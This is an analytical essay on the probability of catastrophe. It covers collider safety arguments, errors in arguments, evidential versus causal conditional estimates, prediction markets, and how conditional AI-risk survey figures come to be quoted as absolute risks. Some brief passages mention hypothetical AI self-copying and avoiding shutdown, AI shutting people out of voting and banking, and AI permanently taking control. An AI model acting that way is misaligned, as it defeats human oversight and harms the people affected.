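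This argument does little to rule out small risks. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent examines the version that relied on the Moon. If the RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, then on the assessors' most conservative assumptions, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's survival rules that out. But if the chance of a catastrophe were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving anyway. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. According to Kent, the assessors at first called a risk of that size "a comfortable margin of error".

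Another analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Ord and colleagues say that this would easily overshadow the two in a billion. That is true only if the chance of catastrophe given a mistake is more than about one in 1.5 million.

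Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival whether such disasters were common or rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised similar worries about black holes. Its physicists published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were even a one in a million chance that the safety argument was flawed, the total probability could be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁴, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

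Several independent arguments can make such an estimate more reliable. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC's safety case combined three such arguments. The first was that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that did not evaporate would probably have properties that made the cosmic-ray evidence apply to them. The third was that the remaining kinds would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

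Ord and colleagues still thought this was not enough. For illustration, they supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, so its probability would have to be below about 0.000015%. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without a further argument.

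### How dangerous is a flawed argument?

The main reply to *Probing the Improbable* is that a flaw in a safety argument does not make the catastrophe likely. If the argument fails, one should go back to what one would have believed without it, and that might already have been a very small probability. In the example of a one-in-a-billion estimate with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the result depends heavily on this number:

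| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | One in a million |
| One in a million | One in 500 million |
| One in a billion | One in a billion |
| One in a trillion | One in a billion |

Allowing for the possibility of a mistake makes the estimate many times larger in the top row, doubles it in the second, and barely changes it in the others.

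Scott Alexander, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, shows that the effect of a possible error in an argument depends on the probability someone would assign without it. If a statistical model gives a politician a 99.9999999% chance of re-election and turns out to have a bug, someone who knew nothing else would go back to about 50%, so the possibility of a bug is a strong reason to be less confident. But if a lottery has a billion players, a mistake about how it works is no reason to think that a particular player, Bob, will win. His chance stays at one in a billion, because the lottery is no more likely to be rigged in his favour than in anyone else's.

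A collider disaster is somewhere between these cases. Unlike Bob, it is not one of a billion equally likely outcomes, and physicists had described ways in which it might happen. But a mistake in the safety argument would not raise the probability to 50%, because often the conclusion is right and only needs a better argument. For example, the risk was still tiny after Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw they had found.

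The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) to giving a 1% chance, without much evidence, to claims that would greatly increase the value of preventing extinction. He says he would happily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the idea that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people he was criticising, replied that his own 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the disputed claim was far more credible than the one about carols. The same question arises for colliders, though Thorstad was not writing about them. Someone who puts the risk given a flawed argument at one in a thousand should be able to say why it is not one in a billion.

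Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate. To the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, they reply that there is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. They also consider that they may be wrong. If there were only a 10% chance that their method was right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

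The reply is right that the size of the correction needs its own argument. But it does not justify figures like 10⁻⁴⁰, because nobody can be that confident about what happens if the physics is wrong. A single safety argument can reduce the probability at most roughly in proportion to its reliability. As Alexander puts it, an argument that someone trusts with 99% confidence can cut the probability by a factor of a hundred, but not by a factor of 10²⁰.

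### Estimates that are not tiny

This correction tends to raise very low estimates and lower very high ones, because they have little room to move the other way. Suppose an argument gives a 99.9% chance that AI will destroy humanity, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk is 30% when the argument is flawed, the total risk is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 93%. The chance of survival rises from 0.1% to about 7%.

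The correction can matter just as much to someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report gave probabilities that multiply to about 0.00002%. A 1% chance that this reviewer's reasoning was badly wrong, with a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, would bring the total risk to at least 0.05%, about 2,500 times the original figure.

Allowing for flaws in the argument could raise or lower a mid-range estimate. The probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his six premises multiply to 5.1%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that his reasoning has a serious flaw. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to about 3%, but if it is 20%, the total rises to nearly 13%. Carlsmith's own doubts about his argument included reasons to think the estimate was too high and reasons to think it was too low.

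## Does a conditional estimate say what the condition would cause?

A conditional estimate does not show how much the condition itself raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe, because futures where the condition holds usually differ from other futures in many other ways. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty wants to know what signing would change, so even an accurate conditional estimate can mislead it badly.

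### Finding out about a treaty and signing one

In an invented example, half of all possible futures are fairly safe and half are dangerous. A treaty on a dangerous technology would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a quarter in both, from 4% to 3% in the safe futures and from 20% to 15% in the dangerous ones.

Suppose that countries tend to sign such treaties when their governments are already cautious, and that this caution is also what makes a future safe. They sign in 80% of the safe futures and 20% of the dangerous ones. Someone who learns that the treaty exists can infer that the future is probably a safe one, and should put the risk at 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%. If there is no treaty, the risk is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.8%, so the treaty seems to cut the risk by two thirds.

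Now suppose countries sign only when near misses have frightened them, so they sign in 20% of the safe futures and 80% of the dangerous ones. The risk is then 12.6% with the treaty and 7.2% without it. The treaty still cuts the risk by a quarter in every future, but comparing these two estimates makes it seem to increase the risk.

The treaty's effect is the difference in risk between imposing it on all the futures, safe and dangerous alike, and preventing it in all of them. The risk with the treaty imposed is written P(C|do(E)), where "do" means that someone brings E about from outside. Here it is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 15% = 9%, compared with 12% if someone prevents the treaty everywhere.

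| | Cautious governments sign | Frightened governments sign |
|---|---|---|
| P(C given treaty) | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| P(C given no treaty) | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| P(C given do(treaty)) | 9% | 9% |
| P(C given do(no treaty)) | 12% | 12% |

The two kinds of probability differ only in how they weight the futures:

P(C|E) = P(C|E, safe) × P(safe|E) + P(C|E, dangerous) × P(dangerous|E)

P(C|do(E)) = P(C|E, safe) × P(safe) + P(C|E, dangerous) × P(dangerous)

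"The risk given a treaty" can be read evidentially or causally. A citizen who hears on the news that countries have signed should use the evidential reading. A government deciding whether to sign needs the causal reading, since it usually knows already how cautious or frightened it is, and it learns little from its own signature about which kind of future it is in.

The second formula works in this example because nothing except the type of future affects both the signing and the risk. In reality, many things would affect both, and nobody could list them all.

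### Conditional prediction markets

In a conditional prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, and they get their money back if the stated condition isn't met. A price of 18 cents suggests a conditional probability of about 18%. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1999 that such prices could guide decisions, and he calls government by this method futarchy. One of his examples in *Conditional Markets* is a pair of prices for war, one if the United States moves its troops and one if it doesn't.

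In 2022, traders using play money put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it did not. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight thought that a no-fly zone probably would raise the risk, since NATO and Russian planes might clash and the conflict escalate, but pointed out that declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and might take other risks, such as sending tanks. The prices could therefore differ by the same amount even if the no-fly zone itself were harmless. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* has a similar example, in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is one in three if one presidential candidate wins and one in four if the other does, although the winner has no effect on it.

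Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a government can't avoid the problem by promising to do whatever the prices favour, even though its choice would then reveal nothing about its leaders, because traders get refunds when a market is cancelled. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to find out which kind it is before the market closes. Someone who buys B at 90 cents makes 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, the price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the buyer gets a refund.

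A user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this market, and traders bid coin B up to 90%. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* objects that the set-up was artificial because traders knew the exact odds, one coin's nature would be revealed before the market closed, and the market price determined which coin to flip. The post compares the result to gerrymandering, which is a reason to design elections carefully rather than give up on them.

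In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices mislead when new information comes out after traders set them but before the decision is made. To avoid this, he proposes allowing people with inside information to trade and making the decision immediately after a period announced in advance. If the decision date is uncertain, traders can bet at each possible date on the available options and on waiting.

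Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests rejecting 5% of the proposals the market would otherwise have passed. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes choosing at random in one case in a thousand and refunding all bets in the other 999. Traders would then be predicting the result of a randomised trial, which measures P(C|do(E)), and the organiser could use their prices to decide the other cases. Commenters on the post doubted that traders would tie up money in bets that almost always end in a refund. They also noted that organisers can randomise only their own decisions, not, for example, whether another company sues them.

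These remedies might work for a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive, but they are much less promising for existential risk. No government is likely to decide at random whether to sign an arms treaty, and leaders in a nuclear crisis will not share everything they know with traders. Long-term bets also pay badly. The post on Manifold points out that a trader who can earn 4% a year in a savings account has little reason to correct a wrong price on a question that resolves years later and may end in a refund. A bet on extinction could never pay out. Prices on nearer events, such as a nuclear launch, are still useful as one piece of evidence among others. Dynomight would like more conditional markets, provided people read them as sceptically as any correlation.

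### Risk factors

Ord's idea of a risk factor also needs the causal reading. A risk factor raises existential risk, often by making other dangers worse, and its size is the difference in existential risk with and without it. His best-known example is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling it out would remove a tenth of the century's existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points.

That guess compares a world without such a war to the world as it is, where a war might or might not happen. The gap between a world with a war and one without is larger. By the law of total probability,

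P(C) − P(C|not F) = P(F) × [P(C|F) − P(C|not F)],

where F is the factor. If the chance of a great-power war this century were 30%, the 1.7 points would imply that existential risk is about 5.6 points higher in a century with such a war.

On the evidential reading, war would not cause all of those 5.6 points. In a century without great-power war, the great powers probably also cooperate on pandemics and AI, and that cooperation would lower the risk even if it had no effect on the chance of war. A race to build powerful AI might both start a war and cause a catastrophe by another route. To measure the effect of preventing war, one has to replace both conditional probabilities with P(C|do(F)) and P(C|do(not F)).

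The causal version is harder to define because there are many ways to bring about "no war". Diplomats might prevent war by settling disputes. A single dictatorship that conquered everyone else could also prevent wars between great powers, but if it were permanent, it might itself be an existential catastrophe. Estimates under "business as usual" have the same weakness, since a world where nobody responds to a danger may be one where the danger never looked serious.

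### Conditional trees

The evidential reading is useful to someone looking for early warnings of a catastrophe, who needs events that would reveal a high risk whether or not they would cause it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, and made careful forecasts on only 13.

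The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A very alarming event that will almost certainly not happen usually scores low, as does a likely event that would hardly change the estimate.

One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like voting, their bank accounts or the internet. One superforecaster gave extinction a probability of 0.1%, the event a probability of 0.5%, and extinction given the event a probability of 10%. The law of total probability supplies the remaining number:

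P(C|not E) = (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% ≈ 0.05%.

The next step is to measure how far each answer would move the forecaster. The researchers used a standard measure of the distance between a new probability p and an old one q, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Moving from 0.1% to 10% gives 0.367, and moving from 0.1% to 0.05% gives 0.00015. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

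0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020.

No question could be worth more to this forecaster than being told for certain whether extinction will happen, which has a value of 0.0079 on the same scale. The question therefore scores 25% of the maximum. That is high for an event with a one in 200 chance, because the forecaster assigns half of the total extinction risk to futures where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

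The other seven superforecasters thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but most of them would barely have changed their estimates. The group's average score was 3.55% of the maximum, and without the eighth forecaster it would have been about 0.5%. The question still came first among those resolving by 2030, so a ranking from eight people can depend heavily on one of them.

McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The gap is a modest achievement because the sites were not trying to find informative questions, but it suggests that much public forecasting about AI has little bearing on extinction.

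The interviewers did not ask whether the links were causal, and some clearly were not. One question was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI in 2070. On average, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction were about a fifth lower if the answer was yes, while those of a separate group of worried experts were about 50% higher. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI. The superforecasters' lower estimates do not mean that preventing people from aligning AGI would make anyone safer.

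### Sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute used similar methods in 2023 to study why people disagree so much about the risk from AI. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

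The arguments changed the forecasts very little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who became less worried cited a reason from outside the project, the attention AI had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The best near-term question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while a no would reassure the concerned group. For a typical pair of participants, one from each side, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

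The change is so small partly because a coherent forecaster cannot expect to be persuaded. By the law of total probability, today's estimate equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates the forecaster expects to hold after hearing the answer. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% and would rise to 10% after a yes can therefore give a yes a probability of at most 1.2%. One answer could still bring the two sides much closer, but at least one side must think that answer unlikely.

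The two groups agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If a catastrophe by 2100 requires such AI, their medians imply conditional estimates of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

Much of that gap was about timing and about what counts as a catastrophe. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Severe harm included a large fall in population or in human well-being, whereas the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. That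 definition excluded a prosperous world in which AI had permanently taken control.

Another very informative question for both groups was whether their peers would become more or less worried over time. The institute thought participants would probably take a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. Persuading those people with a clever speech would not change the risk from AI in the same way, so P(C|E) and P(C|do(E)) differ here too.

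### Checking conditional forecasts

Researchers can immediately test whether someone's estimates are consistent, because P(C|E) × P(E) cannot exceed P(C). McCaslin and colleagues built this check into their survey and asked people to revise any answers that failed it. Forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first.

Passing the test shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other. The test also does not apply to causal estimates, because P(C) need not lie between P(C|do(E)) and P(C|do(not E)). Suppose a treaty would lower the risk from 20% to 10% in the dangerous half of futures and raise it from 4% to 6% in the safe half, perhaps by stopping useful research. If governments sign only in the dangerous futures, the overall risk is 7%. This is lower than both the 8% risk if the treaty were imposed in every future and the 12% risk if it were prevented in every future.

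A conditional forecast can be tested against events only if its condition comes true. If the superforecaster in the worked example was right to give the event a 0.5% chance, there is a 99.5% chance that nobody will be able to test the 10% forecast conditional on it. Researchers can learn something by scoring conditional forecasts on subjects where the conditions are often met, and the institute has tried conditional trees on baseball games. But skill at conditional forecasts about baseball may not carry over to forecasts about AI disasters.

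McCaslin and colleagues also suggest going back to the participants in 2030, when many of the questions will have answers, to see whether they change their estimates of extinction as they predicted. That would test whether people can foresee their own reactions, but not whether they are right about AI.

Forecasts of extinction can't be scored fairly. Anyone alive in 2100 to score them will find that extinction did not happen, so the lowest estimate will always get the best score. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which would give the concerned group's 20% a penalty of 0.04 and the sceptics' 0.12% almost none. But survival would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because it is 99.88% likely on their estimate and 80% likely on the concerned group's. Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible would move only to 56% in favour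 of the sceptics.

### The first results from the XPT

Researchers therefore hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

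In their largest errors on AI, participants all underestimated progress. They had given probabilities for AI systems' scores on three benchmarks and for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given what happened a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result, in July 2025, was the biggest surprise, as the superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the AI errors don't show that they underestimate technology in general.

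Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' low extinction figures or the experts' higher ones. They also don't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and forecasting these is poor preparation for forecasting an unprecedented disaster. The four AI results are also not independent tests, since one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could explain all of them.

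The AI results are better evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 than about how dangerous it would be. Someone who expected AI to improve slowly probably gave AGI by 2070 too low a probability, but may still have been right about what would happen if it arrived. For example, a superforecaster might hold the median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.225% overall and 1% given AGI by 2070. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their overall estimate would rise only to 1%, unless they also came to think AGI more dangerous.

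More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If it happens, it would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI develops, but it would not directly test either group's estimate of how likely AGI is to cause extinction.

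## How do conditional figures come to be read as absolute risk?

A conditional estimate is usually read as absolute because someone has repeated the number without the "if". The easiest case to trace comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that asks AI researchers about the future of their field. Aird listed the 5% from one of these surveys among the unconditional estimates, although respondents were told to assume that the machines would exist.

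### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 responses, some partial, from researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents from six venues. Both surveys defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

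The conditional question begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run impacts on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Three other questions omit the assumption. Their wording is "What probability do you put on" some cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause differs between questions, and one includes a deadline.

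| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming that HLMI will exist | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| The same from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| The same from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

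In 2023 the mean estimate was 9% with the assumption that HLMI exists and 16.2% without it. These answers seem inconsistent, because AI is presumably more likely to cause extinction if HLMI exists than if it never does, so removing the assumption should lower estimates or leave them unchanged. The form of the conditional question may explain this. Respondents have to divide points among five outcomes, two of them good, which may leave fewer for the worst one. People similarly judge a hypothesis less probable when its alternatives are listed separately. Some respondents may also think that humans could lose power permanently without the result being extremely bad.

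Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction because humans can't control AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. The first is one way for the second to happen, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the higher figure could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that a more specific story could seem more likely, as in the Linda experiments. The larger 2023 survey makes noise an unlikely explanation, because the two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference.

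In this survey, leaving out the assumption changes the number very little. The question sets no deadline for HLMI, and someone who is 90% sure that HLMI will exist some day, and sees no risk without it, would convert a conditional 5% into an unconditional 4.5%. Differences in question wording changed the mean by much more. But a reader who doesn't know about the assumption also doesn't know that the estimate covers all future time, and may compare it with estimates for a single century.

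### How the condition went missing

AI Impacts left the assumption out of its own summary of the 2022 results. The summary gives 5% as the median probability that the long-run effect of "advanced AI" will be extremely bad, and the word "assume" appears only further down the page.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) copies that sentence into a table of risk assessments and credits it to "738 AI experts", although only 559 people answered the question. The table also includes Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, such as about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. It describes them as probabilities of human extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe. To someone comparing the 5% with the 1 in 30, AI would seem one and a half times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but it is three times as dangerous by Ord's own estimates, which cover the same period and outcome.

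Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents gave a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes "from AI progress". If this refers to the 38% result from 2023, it leaves out HLMI and changes "at least 10%" to "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues make the second error themselves in one passage, where they write that up to 51.4% of respondents estimated a greater than 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. That can't be right, because the highest median for any question was 10%, so at most half the respondents can have answered above 10%. The correct wording, which they use elsewhere, is "10% or higher". The difference matters because many people choose round numbers such as 10%.

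Journalists have merged the questions too. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, the survey found "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median for the control question was 10%, and the 5% came from the other questions. None of the four questions was about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a heading combines the two extinction questions as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", which omits disempowerment and makes two medians look like the ends of one range.

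In *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends combining the questions. She points out that each version of the extinction question went to a random group of respondents. If the typical researcher gives at least 5% to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, they should give at least 5% to the same outcome at any time. This argument works for the three questions that don't assume HLMI will exist, since the broadest event includes the narrower ones. The HLMI question supports her claim only for researchers who are nearly sure that HLMI will exist, because a conditional probability of 5% is compatible with any lower unconditional one.

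Grace also warns that reducing the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and she thinks AI researchers often worry more about those. Her list of press coverage includes a 2025 article in *The Times* that simplifies the results further. Its headline, "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", includes neither a condition nor a probability.

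Some campaigners state the condition when they report a figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president is Nate Soares, so they have reason to make the risk sound large. But they report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks".

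They are less careful elsewhere in the same paper. In the introduction, they write that "many" experts believe there is "around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction", and they open a later section by calling a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for future AI advances was 5%, and that figure covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Their argument does not depend much on the difference, since they would presumably also find 5% unacceptable. But someone who quoted only the later section would be reporting an absolute 10% risk of extinction, with no deadline or condition.

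### Lists of P(doom) figures

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to an existentially bad outcome from AI. People often give a figure without saying which outcome they mean, by when, or on what condition. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list twelve people's figures, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. They warn that many of the twelve gave no time frame and that "doom" can mean different things. They introduce the list with the AI Impacts mean of 14.4%, which they call an extinction risk within 100 years, although the question also covered disempowerment and the median answer was only 5%.

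A longer list online had 39 names in late 2026. A few entries have notes on what the person meant, and these show how different the estimates are.

| Person | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | A bad outcome if someone creates artificial superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
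| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A catastrophe, after allowing for a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Toby Ord | 10% | An existential catastrophe from AI this century |

Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence, while Bengio's 20% already factors in a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive. Ranking these people by their figures makes Irving look two and a half times as worried as Bengio. Dividing Bengio's 20% by 50% gives about 40% if human-level AI arrives, assuming no risk otherwise, which closes most of the gap. The conditions still differ, since superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI.

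Christiano's place in the ranking depends on which outcome is counted. His 46% includes any way of irreversibly spoiling the future, but he put extinction at only about 20%, which would place him level with Bengio. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10–25% as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as Scher and colleagues quote him. Such an outcome need not mean extinction or even a permanent loss.

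Some entries are based on remarks that were not estimates of the risk. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, considered what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was highly confident about an AI takeover in that case, with odds under 10% or over 90%. The longer list gives his P(doom) as 10–90%, and Grey and Segerie give it as 50%, which may be the midpoint. Both entries present his remark about other people's overconfidence as his own estimate, and both leave out the condition that AI arrives very soon.

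Dates can be wrong too. The longer list dates a figure of 5–50% from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but the source is an interview from May 2011. The later date seems to be when someone looked it up. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gives a figure of over 50% on his own view of the arguments. Once he takes other people's opinions into account, he gives 10–20%, which is the figure newspapers usually quote.

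News stories mix estimates in the same way. Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave his estimate in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presented his position as one prominent figures had held for years, citing Hinton's 10–20% and Elon Musk's 20% without giving a time frame for either. If half the risk in Hinton's estimate fell within the next decade, his answer to Hubinger's question would be 5–10%, and Hubinger would be the more worried. The story is right that they all consider the risk serious, but its numbers can't show that they agree on its size.

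Lists like these show that some well-informed people are very worried and others hardly at all. No plausible conversion between conditional and unconditional estimates would close the gap between Yampolskiy and Andreessen, but the order of the names in the middle means very little.

### An audience at Harvard

A condition can also get lost when researchers compare two surveys. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

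Kestin and Soares took AI Impacts' question about "future AI advances" and added a condition: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Their respondents were therefore asked to assume a version of business as usual, whereas respondents to the original question could allow for government intervention.

Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, which the paper counts as 50%. Afterwards it was in the 60–80% range, counted as 70%. The paper compares the 50% figure with the AI researchers' median of 5%. It mentions the added condition as one of several reasons for the gap. The others are that people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, that they picked from seven ranges while the researchers typed a number, and that AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

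The condition alone can't explain much of the gap. Someone who estimates a 50% risk if companies proceed unimpeded can have an overall estimate of 5% only if they think that scenario is at most 10% likely. Few people in 2026 can have been that confident that governments would intervene. Self-selection probably explains more. The answer format may also have contributed, because five of the seven ranges were above 20%, and someone with no firm view might well choose the middle one.

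Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect of the condition by asking half the audience the question without it. Because they didn't, nobody can separate the condition's effect from the others.

The authors' other caveats mostly concern the change from 50% to 70%. They point out that people who have just heard a talk may feel pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll, and that one event with one speaker may not be typical. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though the authors consider that too few to show a trend.

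The paper's abstract states the condition when describing the survey's scope, but omits it from the result, "the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70%". A journalist who copied only the result would report the conditional figure as an absolute risk.

### "Overall" and "if"

Readers can mistake a conditional figure for an absolute one when it is described as "overall". One entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest gave about 12% as the "overall probability" of an existential catastrophe related to AGI. This was the sum of about 6% from loss of control and 6% from other routes, such as AI making a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. The figure was "overall" because it included every route, but it was still conditional on AGI by 2070.

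Their calculation started from an unconditional figure. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred, which multiply to about 17%. They divided this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get 26%, then judged that 45% of such catastrophes would be irrecoverable, which gives 12%. Without the division, the answer would have been about 8%, which is what most readers would expect an "overall" figure to mean.

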